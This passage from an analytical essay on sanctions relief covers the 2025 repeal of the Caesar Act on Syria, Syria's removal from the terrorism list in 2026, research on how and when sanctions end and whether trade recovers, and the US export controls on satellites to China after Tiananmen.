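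Congress repealed only one of these laws. The 2003 act and the chemical weapons law are still law, and a later president could restore their restrictions without a vote in Congress. According to JINSA's *Comprehensive List and Status of U.S. Sanctions on Syria*, a table from a Washington think tank, ending the restrictions permanently would require the president to certify that Syria had made progress in peace talks with Israel and had paid restitution to the victims of its chemical attacks.

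Trump's order of 30 June 2025 also ended the national emergency that the six older orders were based on. OFAC removed 518 names from its blocking list. But Trump kept a separate Syria emergency from 2019 and widened it to cover Assad's associates, and OFAC listed 139 people and organisations around the same time. A later president could build on that emergency to sanction the new government.

Sharaa was himself on the US terrorism list until 7 November 2025. For the first months, General License 25, which OFAC issued on 23 May, allowed foreign firms to deal with the government.

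### Seven conditions, 180 days at a time

The Caesar Act was named after the code name of a Syrian military police photographer who smuggled out pictures of prisoners Assad's jailers had tortured and killed. It required the president to sanction any foreign person who knowingly did significant business with the Syrian government, helped it produce oil or gas, or sold it significant construction or engineering services, which a country needs to rebuild after a war.

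To suspend the sanctions, the president had to find that Syria met seven conditions, which Tama groups into six:

1. Syrian and Russian aircraft were no longer attacking civilians.
2. Besieged areas had regular access to aid, travel and medical care.
3. The government was releasing all political prisoners and opening its prisons to human rights investigators.
4. Syrian, Russian and Iranian forces and their allies had stopped deliberately attacking hospitals, schools, homes and markets.
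5. The government was taking steps to meet its treaty commitments on chemical and nuclear weapons, and was moving towards signing the ban on biological weapons.
6. Displaced Syrians could return safely and voluntarily.
7. The government was taking verifiable steps to hold war criminals to account.

Even if Syria had met all the Caesar Act's conditions, the president could have suspended the sanctions for at most 180 days at a time, and they had to return if he found that Syria no longer met the conditions. Syria's relief would have depended on renewal, as Russia's trade status did under Jackson–Vanik. Only repeal or expiry could end the act. It was due to expire in December 2024, but on December 23, fifteen days after Assad fled, a new law extended it to the end of 2029.

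The president could also waive the act for 180 days on grounds of national security, whether or not Syria had met its conditions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued such a waiver in May 2025. In November, with the waiver about to expire, he found that Syria met all the conditions and suspended the sanctions for another 180 days, except for dealings involving Russia or Iran, according to the State Department's *Determination To Suspend the Imposition of Sanctions* (2025).

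A company that signed a contract in May 2025 would have needed nine such renewals to reach the end of 2029, the last two from Trump's successor. A port or a power station takes longer than that to pay for itself. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued after a visit to Syria that long-term investors and neighbouring governments were waiting for full repeal. Just Security's *Caesar Act Repeal and the Syria Sanctions Removal Report Card* also describes investors holding back during the waiver and the suspension. Both accounts come from people who wanted the sanctions gone, but they match how banks behaved over Iran, where relief also had to be renewed.

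### Who wanted repeal, and who didn't

Some of the people who had campaigned for the Caesar Act now campaigned against it. Mouaz Moustafa, who runs the Syrian Emergency Task Force, had spent five years getting it passed. The Jerusalem Post's *Syrian Jews helped repeal Caesar Act sanctions on Syria after Assad's fall* describes how he worked for repeal in 2025 with Henry Hamra, a Brooklyn cantor whose family had led the Jewish community in Damascus. Moustafa told Al-Monitor (2025) that the photographer and the victims' families also wanted the law repealed. In September, the Syrian American Council brought dozens of lawyers, doctors and business owners to the Capitol.

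The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also backed repeal, arguing in its *Letter to Congress in Support of the Repeal of the Caesar Act* (2025) that other laws were enough to punish Assad's officials. The State Department favoured repeal, and Trump's envoy Tom Barrack phoned at least half a dozen lawmakers, according to Semafor's *Republican bucks White House push to remove Syria sanctions*. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, and Representative Joe Wilson, a Republican, led the effort in Congress.

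Some pro-Israel organisations lobbied to keep the sanctions, calling Syria a possible threat to Israel and to its own Alawite and Druze minorities. Israeli officials, reportedly including Ron Dermer, a close aide to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, contacted lawmakers directly (Kurdistan24's *The White House is pressuring Congress to Lift Sanctions on Syria*).

Most of the sceptics in Congress wanted to use the Caesar Act for new purposes rather than keep it as it was. Senators Lindsey Graham and Chris Van Hollen proposed to make relief depend on fighting ISIS, protecting minorities and keeping peace with Israel, and a House committee advanced a conditional bill by Representative Mike Lawler. None of these conditions was among the original seven. Congress had changed the conditions for relief in the same way with Russia.

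The last obstacle was Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The leaders needed his approval to put repeal in the annual defence bill. Mast was willing to repeal the act if the law included a provision for bringing the sanctions back. Supporters of repeal replied that even hinting at their return would undermine companies' confidence, according to Ammon News' *Republican Lawmaker Retracts Opposition to Ending Caesar Act*. Sharaa met Mast in Washington in November, at a meeting that Trump supporters had arranged, according to Middle East Eye. Mast then agreed to a text without that provision.

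The Senate passed the $901 billion defence bill by 77 to 20 on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day. Repeal was one short section in a bill of well over a thousand pages, so nobody had to vote on Syria alone. The tally is therefore weak evidence of how many senators wanted to help Syria.

### Reports instead of conditions

The sceptics got a reporting requirement. The U.S. Congress told the president to report within 90 days of the repeal, and then every 180 days for four years, on whether Syria is:

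- acting against ISIS and other terrorist groups;
- removing foreign fighters from senior posts;
- upholding the rights of religious and ethnic minorities;
- refraining from unprovoked attacks on its neighbours, including Israel;
- carrying out its March 2025 agreement with the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces;
- combating money laundering and terrorist financing;
- prosecuting serious human rights abuses committed since Assad fell;
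- combating the drug trade.

If the president cannot certify this for two periods in a row, he "may consider whether to impose targeted sanctions on individuals under existing authorities". He could already do that, so the clause gives him no new power, and it does not require him to act. The clause also rules out sanctions on imported goods. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, published the Syrian American Council's account of how negotiators removed the word "conditions" from the text.

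The reports still matter a little. They run into 2030, so the next president will have to sign some of them, and an unfavorable report would give opponents of Syria's government an official finding to cite. A cautious bank might take that into account, but it is a much weaker threat than a 180-day suspension, which expired unless renewed.

### Off the terrorism list

The terrorism listing was the last large barrier, and it affected banks in particular. By then the Treasury had said that American banks could process payments involving Syrian banks and hold accounts for them. But other Treasury rules still restricted financial dealings with listed governments, and a bank could face lawsuits if money reached terrorists. In July 2026 Shaheen, Wilson and other members of Congress wrote to Rubio about the "immense perceived risk" to banks of dealing with a listed country, according to Alpert's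 *U.S. Removes Last Major Legal Barrier to Syria's Economic Reintegration* (Bourse & Bazaar Foundation, 2026).

The listing also brought foreign-made goods under US export controls if more than 10% of their content was American. For most countries the threshold is 25%. A Turkish generator with 15% American parts would be subject to US rules if shipped to Syria but not if shipped to Jordan. Removal from the list does not change this until the Commerce Department rewrites its rules, and in August 2026 the administration was still expecting the department to do so.

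Trump notified Congress on 8 July 2026, after meeting Sharaa in Ankara, that he would remove Syria from the list of state sponsors of terrorism. The removal took effect on 24 August, after the 45-day notice period, and HTS came off its remaining terrorism list the same day. The Treasury amended its regulations a month later, on 24 September (Eyon (2026), in *U.S. Treasury updates sanctions rules after Syria's removal from terrorism list*).

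Syria seems to have made a concession unrelated to terrorism in exchange for its removal from the terrorism list. During the delisting talks, Damascus agreed to cut its imports of Russian oil drastically, according to three sources cited by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (2026). In his public statement, Rubio mentioned only Syria's steps and commitments against terrorism.

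### Did business follow?

Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shibani, said just before the delisting that there was "no longer any obstacle to investment". Three months later the results were mixed.

| Kind of business | What governments and firms announced | What had happened by late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Links to foreign banks | The Treasury allowed them; Syria was still seeking them in September | JPMorgan helped Syria issue one letter of credit in October |
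| Card payments | Mastercard and Qatar's QNB announced their plan in May | QNB's customers could make international payments |
| New banks | Turkish and Jordanian banks applied for licences | Syria had granted none |
| Telecoms | Kuwait's Zain won a 25-year licence with a $747 million bid in June | Service due to start in 2027 |
| Reconstruction | Contracts and agreements worth over $1.75 billion at a Damascus trade fair in September | No published total of money spent |

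Western banks "remain shy", according to Domat (2026) in *Syria's Return to Global Finance Hampered by Banking Sector*, the source for much of this account. The letter of credit, for a deal with Saudi Aramco, was Syria's first in more than a decade. Syria's central bank had reactivated its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in March, so it already had a link to the dollar system, but importers need ordinary banks with accounts abroad. In late September, Syria was still trying to restore the correspondent accounts that banks keep with one another to make payments across borders (Hammoud (2026), in *Syria seeks correspondent banking links as seven delegations eye new banks*).

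The investment figures mostly reflect signed agreements. Saudi Arabia signed a package covering aviation, telecoms and water in February 2026. The trade fair's total comes from *IMAR 2026 ends with contracts, agreements worth over $1.75 billion* (Jeles, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, which has an incentive to count generously. Even if accurate, the total is under 1% of the $216 billion that the World Bank estimates reconstruction will cost. In October the Emirati developer Eagle Hills signed a framework agreement, which normally leaves the contracts for later (Deeb, 2026, *In presence of President al-Sharaa, Syria signs deal with UAE's Eagle Hills*). The state agency now also writes about the gap between deals and projects. Its *French investments in Syria* (Attal, 2026), published a year after French and Syrian firms set up a joint business council, describes a move from partnership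 agreements to "implementation challenges".

Syria still got better relief than Iran did in 2016. Washington lifted both layers of its sanctions on Syria, so an American bank could help the country issue a letter of credit. US officials also helped firms enter Syria, with fast-track approvals and investment guides (Oweis 2026, *US directly engaged in Syria's economic recovery, State Department official says*).

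### Law, banks and doubts about Damascus

It is hard to tell how much of the remaining caution comes from the old sanctions. Before August 2026 the usual explanation was the terrorism listing, but now the complaints are more often about Syria's own banks. Domat quotes the Union of Arab Banks, which says that outside channels have reopened "considerably faster" than local banks can use them. Syria runs largely on cash, and its banks still need an independent review of their loans and other assets. The Financial Action Task Force last completed an evaluation of Syria's money-laundering controls in 2006 and is only now preparing another, so foreign banks have little outside evidence to rely on.

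Some legal risk also remains. American victims of terrorism who blame Syria have until late February 2027, six months after its delisting, to file claims for the years when it was on the list. A lender to the Syrian state might sensibly wait to see how large those claims are.

Syria's government may also deter investors. Sharaa once commanded al-Qaeda's branch in Syria and broke with the network in 2016. The Washington Times (2025) reported that some in Congress cited his Islamist past as a reason not to lift the sanctions without conditions. Forces linked to his government have taken part in sectarian violence, and the repeal law refers to a "massacre of religious minorities" since Assad's fall. When Druze and Bedouin fighters clashed in the summer of 2025, Israel stopped Sharaa from sending his security forces to the south. An investor in the south could reasonably doubt that Damascus could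 protect a project, even if US law allowed it.

The difference between Zain and Western banks suggests that US law still mattered. Both faced the same government in Damascus, but Zain made its bid two months before the delisting, while Western banks mostly stayed away. Zain had less to fear from American regulators than a bank that clears dollars. The comparison is weak, though, because Zain also knows the region better and may expect help from Gulf governments. If Western banks are still staying out in 2027, with the claims window closed and the Commerce rules rewritten, that would suggest Syria's banks and politics are the main cause.

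### Would a change of policy have been enough?

Presidential support and a change of regime are not enough to explain why Congress repealed the Syria sanctions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, three presidents in a row supported releasing Russia from Jackson–Vanik, yet Russia still had to wait.

Unlike Russia, Syria was still being harmed by the law. Russia's yearly status had done it little harm, but Syria's six-month waivers left it without the investment it needed, and its advocates could point to ruined cities. They were also unusually hard to dismiss, because members of Congress who had voted for the Caesar Act out of sympathy for Assad's victims now heard many of the same people asking for its repeal. Moustafa doubts that repeal would have happened without the Syrian Jewish community, which could answer Israel's objections in a way other groups could not. He led the campaign and may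 be generous to allies, but the point is plausible.

A government that had only changed its policy would have lacked most of this. If Assad had stayed in power, stopped the bombing, opened the prisons and met the other conditions, the families in the photographs would probably not have lobbied for him. Moustafa has said that the law was aimed at "the machinery of death of the Assad regime". The seventh condition would also have required Assad to support justice for his own government's crimes. If he had met it, the act would have offered him 180 days of relief.

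A government that reforms without falling has a better chance of getting off the terrorism list than of having Congress repeal its sanctions. The United States removed Iraq from the list in 2004 after overthrowing Saddam Hussein, but it removed Libya in 2006 with Muammar Gaddafi still in power, after he gave up his weapons programmes. Syria's removal also seems to have followed the route that needs no change of leaders, since only that route requires 45 days' notice. So a target that changes its conduct and keeps its leaders can realistically hope for relief a president can grant alone, such as waivers, licences and delisting, but it should not count on Congress to repeal a statute.

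## What studies of many sanctions show about their end

Russia, Cuba and Iran are well known partly because relief came late, did not last or never came, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens. Scholars once made a similar mistake about whether sanctions work. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) recall in *Economic Sanctions*, a review of the field, that thirty years ago most political scientists thought they did not. That view rested largely on cases such as Cuba, which had run long and become famous because the target had not given way. Researchers who studied large numbers of sanctions found that about a quarter had worked. When they counted threats as well, they found that targets had changed their policy in more than half of cases.

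Successful relief is easy to forget. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) reports that President Obama lifted sanctions on 44 countries within months of taking office in 2009. George W. Bush's administration had imposed them on governments that refused to exempt Americans from the International Criminal Court.

### Most sanctions end

Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel, of the German research institute GIGA, built the International Sanctions Termination dataset from the official documents by which governments impose, change and lift sanctions. Their 2019 article used an early version with 292 cases, covering sanctions that the United States, the EU, the UN and regional organisations imposed between 1990 and 2015, plus older ones still in force in 1990. By 2018, about 85% of these sanctions had been lifted.

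| Sender | Cases | Average duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 150 | 8 years |
| European Union | 75 | 6 years |
| United Nations | 32 | 7 years |
| Regional organisations | about 35 | 5 years |

The full dataset has 399 cases and runs to 2018. Its project page, GIGA's *The Termination of International Sanctions*, gives a lower share of sanctions lifted, just over 74%. Part of the drop is probably due to sanctions imposed from 2016 to 2018, which had little time to end.

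Fewer than a third of the 399 cases, at most 133, ended with the target giving the sender everything it wanted. Senders lifted about 295 of the sanctions, so at least 160 ended without full compliance. Some senders keep sanctions in place forever after getting what they asked for, as Congress nearly did with Russia, but many others lift them before the target fully complies.

The 85% still overstates how many targets got free of sanctions. The dataset has a separate case for each sender, and more than 50 of the 109 sanctioned countries faced several senders at once. Those senders lifted their sanctions in the same year less than a third of the time. Between 2010 and 2014, for example, the EU gradually took Zimbabwean officials and companies off its blacklist while American sanctions continued. Belgium pressed for the diamond companies to be removed, and Britain resisted. A European diplomat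 told the researchers that people in Zimbabwe tended to mix up the EU and American sanctions.

A sanction can also count as ended and then return, so a count of endings doesn't measure how long relief lasted. Attia and Grauvogel cite the nuclear sanctions on Iran as an example of restrictions that ended after the target complied, though Trump had restored them by the time of writing.

The United States imposed sanctions over the International Criminal Court on dozens of countries at once and cared little about most of them, but these cases change the figures only slightly. If all 44 are in the early dataset, removing them lowers the share of sanctions lifted from 85% to about 82%.

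### Few American sanctions say how they end

Only 5% of US decisions to impose sanctions included an expiry date, and around 10% provided for a review. More than a third of the US documents stated no clear objective. The Caesar Act on Syria was unusual in having both conditions and an expiry date, and Congress extended it when that date came. Most UN sanctions had review provisions and clearly worded requirements for relief.

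Attia and Grauvogel argue that precise goals and regular reviews make sanctions easier to lift. The EU's 1989 arms embargo on China, which has no review clause or expiry date, was still formally in place thirty years later, although it had practically no effect on European arms sales. Attia and Grauvogel also think that senders who have invested heavily in committees and expert panels can become more reluctant to drop a sanction that has failed.

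Clearer conditions may not bring faster relief by themselves, though, because senders probably set clear conditions when they want something limited. After a coup, the African Union suspends the country until it restores constitutional rule. It suspended Mauritania in 2005, Guinea in 2008 and Niger in 2010, and none of these sanctions lasted more than about two years. The demand was clear, but local politicians could also meet it by agreeing on a handover. Vague sanctions on a hostile government might have lasted just as long if their conditions had been clearer.

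### Do laws outlast orders?

The Global Sanctions Database, which economists in the United States and Europe maintain, has 1,547 cases in its fourth release. They run from 1950 to 2023, a longer period than Attia and Grauvogel's data cover. Among sanctions that have ended, those of the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, those of the 1960s about nine years, and those of the 2010s 2.7 years.

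Most of that apparent improvement may not be real. A sanction imposed in 2015 counts as ended only if it ended within eight years, so the average for recent decades leaves out the longest sanctions, which are still in force. Of the sanctions imposed in the 2020s, 95% were still in force. In every period, many sanctions end quickly and a few last for decades. Felbermayr and colleagues add that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, possibly because these cost the sender so little.

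Duration analysis can include sanctions that have not ended, because it estimates the chance that a sanction still in force will end in the next period. A sanction that has run for ten years without ending counts as ten years of evidence. Hatipoğlu (2014), in *A story of institutional misfit*, applied this method to American sanctions in the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions database. Sanctions imposed by law were expected to outlast those imposed by executive order, because more people can block the repeal of a law, and Hatipoğlu found that they did.

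The finding fits the amendment that stayed in force against Russia for 18 years after it complied, but it doesn't prove that putting sanctions into law makes them last longer. Congress tends to legislate against governments it strongly dislikes, and sanctions on those governments might last as long no matter who imposed them. The two categories also overlap, since the Cuban embargo ran for more than thirty years before Congress wrote it into law.

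Two other studies suggest how legislative lock-in could work. Krustev and Morgan (2011) argued in *Ending Economic Coercion* that bargaining between sender and target explains why short sanctions end, while domestic political change matters more the longer sanctions last. In *The termination of international sanctions*, Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest (2020) separately estimated the chance that the target complies and the chance that the sender capitulates. Targets were more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics unstable. Senders were more likely to give up after a change of leader, or when the two governments were politically aligned.

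Ending a long sanction therefore often takes a new leader in the sending country. If the sanction is an American statute, the new president also needs the support of Congress. Neither a change of leader nor agreement between the president and Congress has much to do with whether the target kept its side of a bargain, so good conduct alone may not earn a government relief.

### Does trade come back?

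The most careful estimate comes from *From Imposition to Lifting* (Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues, 2026), which studies complete bans on trade that senders imposed and lifted between 1950 and 2019. It covers 795 pairs of countries under such bans, counting each direction of trade separately, and 46,495 pairs that were never under one. It follows trade for up to ten years after the ban ended.

Their model compares changes in trade between the two groups:

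log of trade = effect of the sanction + exporter's conditions that year + importer's conditions that year + the pair's usual level + error

The second and third terms control for anything that affects all of a country's trade, such as a recession. The fourth controls for fixed features of the pair, such as distance. The sanction effect can differ for every combination of starting year, ending year and year since the start. The study then averages these effects separately for the years under sanctions and the years after.

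While the bans were in force, they reduced trade by about 58% on average (the effect in the logarithmic model was −0.859, and e^−0.859 − 1 ≈ −0.58). After the bans ended, the average effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so trade was back to roughly the level expected without the sanction.

That sounds reassuring, but the average is imprecise. In a version of the analysis that stops in 2010, the estimate for the years after lifting is 0.069 with a standard error of 0.227. The usual 95% range then runs from a loss of 31% to a gain of 67%. The average also hides a large difference by length:

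- After sanctions of six years or less, trade rose above its earlier level.
- After longer sanctions, there was little sign that it returned to that level.

The result for long sanctions depends on few episodes. The study sorts pairs into groups by the years in which their sanctions began and ended, and 27 of the 37 groups had sanctions of six years or less. But one group with 14-year sanctions supplies 39% of all observations under sanctions, and another with nine-year sanctions supplies 18%. If something else held back trade in those two groups, the finding could largely reflect their circumstances rather than the effect of long sanctions in general.

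The results here also depend heavily on method. On the same data, the older standard method gives a loss of only 38% during sanctions and a significant gain afterwards. It is flawed because it compares some pairs sanctioned later with pairs sanctioned earlier, including pairs that are still recovering. *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) used the older method on an earlier version of the database, and the 2024 review lists it among the papers that found harm to trade persisting after sanctions ended. Economists have therefore reported a lasting loss, a gain and no clear effect from largely the same data.

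### Senders don't lift sanctions at random

A deeper problem with all these estimates is that a sender usually lifts sanctions because something has changed: a war has ended, a government has fallen, or two countries have reconciled. Any of these would raise trade by itself. Syria got both a new government and sanctions relief in 2025, and no method that looks only at its trade could show which affected trade more. The rebound after short sanctions may also have another cause. Some sanctions are short because the dispute was minor, and trade would recover quickly from a minor dispute anyway.

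Kwon and colleagues tested for this by checking whether trade was already shifting just before sanctions ended. They found no significant change in the final year, but their estimate for that year was 0.371, equivalent to trade being about 45% higher, with a standard error of 0.349. With an estimate this imprecise, they could easily have missed a sizeable early recovery. A second test, comparing the sanction's effect in the last two years before lifting, showed almost no difference, which is more reassuring. But neither test could detect a change that came at the same time as the relief, such as the fall of Assad.

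Two choices in the data probably make recovery look better than it was. The main model uses the logarithm of trade, which is undefined at zero, so pairs of countries that never resumed trading drop out of the average after sanctions are lifted. A separate analysis covers whether pairs trade at all. The study also leaves out the years after a sender reimposes a complete ban. This makes sense for measuring the effect of lifting sanctions, but it means that relief a sender later withdraws hardly lowers the average.

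Complete trade bans are now rare. They covered 3% of all country pairs in the early 1990s but have covered less than 0.1% since 2003. In 2023, about 80% of sanctioned pairs faced only measures such as asset freezes and travel bans. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), which pools trade, financial and travel sanctions, estimates that trade falls by about 18% immediately and that the effect is still large more than a decade later. Many sanctions end within a decade, so the damage may outlast them, but the estimate tracks trade from the start of sanctions and does not isolate the ones that ended.

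Trade in goods recovers most easily. In early 2018 Iran sold nearly as much oil as before the sanctions, but the large European banks stayed away. Few studies examine banks and investment after relief. The 2024 review cites studies that found the harm to foreign investment and economic growth outlasted the sanctions, but some older studies may have the same flaws as the older trade estimates. In August 2025, *The Determinants of Post-Sanctions Economic Recovery*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, still described the aftermath of sanctions as understudied.

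### Is "often" fair?

Measuring how often promised relief fails to arrive would require counting the targets that did what the sender asked and checking how many got relief. The Global Sanctions Database records why a sanction ended, so it can show how many lifted sanctions had succeeded. But a target that complied and is still waiting for relief appears only as a sanction in force, as Russia would have from 1994 to 2012.

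Of the 455 cases in which senders cited human rights, about 40% ended in total or partial success and another 40% or so were still in force in 2023, roughly 182 cases each. The rest ended in failure or a settlement. Some of the targets still under sanctions may already have done what the sender asked, but there can be no more than about 182 such cases.

| Share of targets still under sanctions that had complied | Cases | Share of all complying targets still waiting |
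| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18 | 9% |
| 25% | 46 | 20% |
| 50% | 91 | 33% |
| 100% | 182 | 50% |

Even in the unrealistic last row, which assumes that every remaining target complied, half of the complying targets got their sanctions lifted. A more plausible guess for the first column is below a quarter, which would put the failures at one in five or fewer. This limit is uncertain because senders themselves declare whether a sanction succeeded, and a government that wants to drop a failed policy has a reason to call it a success. The limit also counts relief that came 18 years late.

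The claim that promised relief often fails to arrive is too strong for sanctions in general if it means that the law never changes. It is much easier to defend for long sanctions, where the law may change only when a new leader takes office, an American statute slows the change further, and trade shows little sign of full recovery afterwards. American sanctions last eight years on average, two years past the point at which Kwon and colleagues stop seeing a rebound, although a few very old cases raise that average. Nobody has yet measured how many firms return after financial sanctions end, or how often a later government takes the relief back, and Iran's relief failed at both of those steps.

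## Satellites and Tiananmen: technology controls fixed by law

American sanctions tend to last longer when Congress writes them into law, and the same has been true of controls on technology. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress suspended exports of satellites, arms and police equipment to China. In 1998, after a scandal over launches on Chinese rockets, it put every American commercial satellite under the export rules for weapons, whoever the buyer was. Satellite makers eventually won relief from the 1998 law for sales to most of the world, but not to China, and the Tiananmen law is still in force.

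### Reform or the national interest

The main Tiananmen sanctions are in section 902 of Public Law 101-246, which Congress passed in 1990. It suspended seven things, including exports of satellites for launch in China, crime-control equipment, and anything on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016) describes two ways for a president to end a suspension:

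- **A report of reform.** The president tells Congress that China has made progress on political reform throughout the country, including Tibet. The law mentions lifting martial law, freeing political prisoners, halting reprisals against peaceful dissent and ending the jamming of Voice of America broadcasts.
- **A national-interest waiver.** The president tells Congress that ending the suspension is in the US national interest. China need not do anything. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted that people consider this the easiest waiver standard to meet.

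Presidents waived the controls by citing the national interest. On 19 December 1989, six months after the crackdown, President George H.W. Bush used a similar clause in an earlier law to let China launch three American-built satellites. The same day, he signed a ban on US Export-Import Bank financing for trade with China and immediately waived it. By February 1998, he and President Clinton had issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects, according to *China*, the Congressional Research Service's chronology of the satellite dispute. One of Bush's nine projects and five of Clinton's eleven were for China's own use.

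Russia met the condition in Jackson–Vanik but waited 18 years to be released from the amendment. China got its satellite launches without meeting any condition on reform, so it had little reason to reform to get them.

### Launches in exchange for missile pledges

The United States soon began using satellite licences to bargain with China over missiles. It imposed sanctions on Chinese companies in 1991 and 1993 for sending missile technology to Pakistan, and these also blocked satellite exports. American aerospace executives, including C. Michael Armstrong, who ran the satellite maker Hughes, lobbied against the sanctions in 1993 and 1994. Clinton waived them in November 1994, after China promised not to export certain missiles.

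In November 2000 China went further, promising not to help any country develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons and to publish a list of controlled missile exports. The United States waived sanctions for past transfers and agreed to resume processing satellite licences, which the State Department had stopped doing that February. This relief lasted just over nine months. On 1 September 2001 the United States sanctioned another Chinese company over missile technology for Pakistan, blocking satellite licences for two years. New sanctions in September 2003 blocked them for another two years. China made no commercial launches in the three years after 2000. Unlike Trump when he left the Iran deal, the Bush administration could point to evidence that China had not fully kept its side.

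### A rocket failure in 1996

By then Congress had also made it harder to sell satellites to anyone abroad. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. China blamed a bad solder joint in the guidance system, and insurers wanted outsiders to check that explanation. Loral led a review committee that met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing. The committee gave China its report before consulting the State Department's licensing officials. Hughes had also advised China after a failed launch in January 1995, and a Commerce Department official had approved its report without asking the State or Defense Departments.

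In April 1998 the New York Times revealed that prosecutors were investigating Loral and Hughes. Two months earlier Clinton had waived the Tiananmen sanctions for another Loral satellite, although the Justice Department had warned that the waiver could harm a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. Investigators reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the decision. Loral later settled with the State Department for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million.

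Experts disagreed about how much American engineers' advice on China's satellite rockets had helped its missiles, which share many of the same technologies. At least three classified studies reportedly concluded that the advice had harmed US security. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, thought that China's missiles had improved "only incrementally". The advice caused more concern than the satellites themselves.

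### Why the president could not move satellites back

Bush and Clinton moved commercial satellites from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list in two stages, in 1992 and 1996, as the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* recounts. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1999 returned them to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* pointed out that the Loral incident predated the 1996 move, so the move could not have caused it.

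A president can normally take an item off the Munitions List 30 days after notifying Congress, under a rule in the U.S. Code (2012). But in *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, Congress ordered satellites moved to the list "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrode that rule. Satellites became the only items on the list that the president had no legal power to adjust, according to the White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites*. Congress set no expiry date, no waiver and no condition that would end the listing, so only another act of Congress could end it.

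The act kept the president's power to waive the Tiananmen sanctions for individual satellites but made it harder to use. Each waiver now required a justification covering 13 points, including the satellite's military features and the number of jobs at stake in each state. The February 1998 waiver for Loral appears to have been the last for a satellite.

Munitions rules apply to sales to every country, so an American company selling a television satellite to a French operator now needed a State Department licence. The State Department had no deadline for deciding, whereas the Commerce Department had normally had 90 days.

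### How much business did American companies lose?

The industry said the controls were driving customers to Europe. In 2001, *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* in the Los Angeles Times reported that the US share of the world market had fallen by 30 percentage points in a single year. The Space Review also found a steep fall but did not attribute all of it to the controls. In 2012, the news site Issue Number One published figures from the Aerospace Industries Association, an industry lobby. Hoffner (2020) is the main critic of such figures, in the CSIS commentary *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*. ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers goods on the Munitions List.

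| Source | Earlier US share | Later US share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study in the Los Angeles Times | 75% in 1999 | 45% in 2000 |
| The Space Review | 83% on average before the 1999 change | 50% afterwards |
| Air Force-led study of 2007, cited by Hoffner | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| Industry association, in Issue Number One | 75% in 1995 | 25% in 2005 |
| Industry data, cited by Hoffner | | 69% in 2013 |

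The earlier shares range from 63% to 83%, so the sources were probably not all measuring the same thing. Estimates of lost sales differ even more. The Air Force-led study surveyed companies and found $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 1% of US space revenue. The industry association's members put their losses at $20.8 billion a year, which is hard to believe because on the same basis it would be about a third of all US space revenue.

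Hoffner's strongest point is that the US share recovered before Congress changed the law. By 2009 it was returning to its earlier level, and in 2013, with the controls still in place, it reached 69%. Hoffner blames much of the earlier fall on the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the American satellite companies Iridium and Globalstar. Companies also record a satellite's revenue in the year of launch, often at least three years after the order. Many satellites launched in 1996–98 were therefore ordered when munitions rules still applied, and American makers were doing well.

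The controls may still have done harm. Hoffner concedes that the US share might have been higher without them, and the 1998 act added requirements, such as Defense Department monitors whom the exporter had to pay for. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, 223 respondents said that US rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer "ITAR-free" products, which contain no American parts controlled under munitions rules. Even so, the French makers of the best-known ITAR-free satellites had dropped the line by 2013, and their most profitable model turned out to contain controlled American parts.

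The loss is clearest in China. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to US export rules after the 1999 change, and they turned to European makers instead. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department when it lost authority over satellites, described the industry's losses as "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). He was too pessimistic about the world market but may have been right about China.

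### Relief for everyone except China

In September 2000 an industry column in Via Satellite (2000) promised that the Satellite Industry Association would press the next Congress to change the law, but the change took six Congresses. Defense Secretary Robert Gates became an important ally of the industry, complaining in 2010 that European manufacturers were using their freedom from US controls as a selling point.

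Gates helped turn a complaint about lost sales into an argument about security. If American suppliers lost foreign customers, the US military would have fewer healthy companies to buy from. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (April 2012) concluded that communications satellites without classified parts and lower-performance Earth-observation satellites were not purely military. The White House said that leaving the law unchanged would itself harm national security.

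President Obama signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2013 on 2 January 2013. Section 1261 repealed the 1998 rule, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*. The president could again move satellites to the Commerce list after telling Congress that the move was in the national security interest. Most commercial satellites moved to that list in November 2014.

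The act also barred exporting those satellites to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, and launching them from those countries or on their governments' rockets. Inside Defense's *Satellite Controls* notes that the president can waive the ban case by case in the national interest, after notifying Congress. Hoffner argues that keeping the ban made the rest of the reform possible. Mike Gold, an executive at the space company Bigelow Aerospace, said in 2010 that "you have to completely take China off the table". Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the change, later confirmed that keeping the embargo was a legal condition of the reform.

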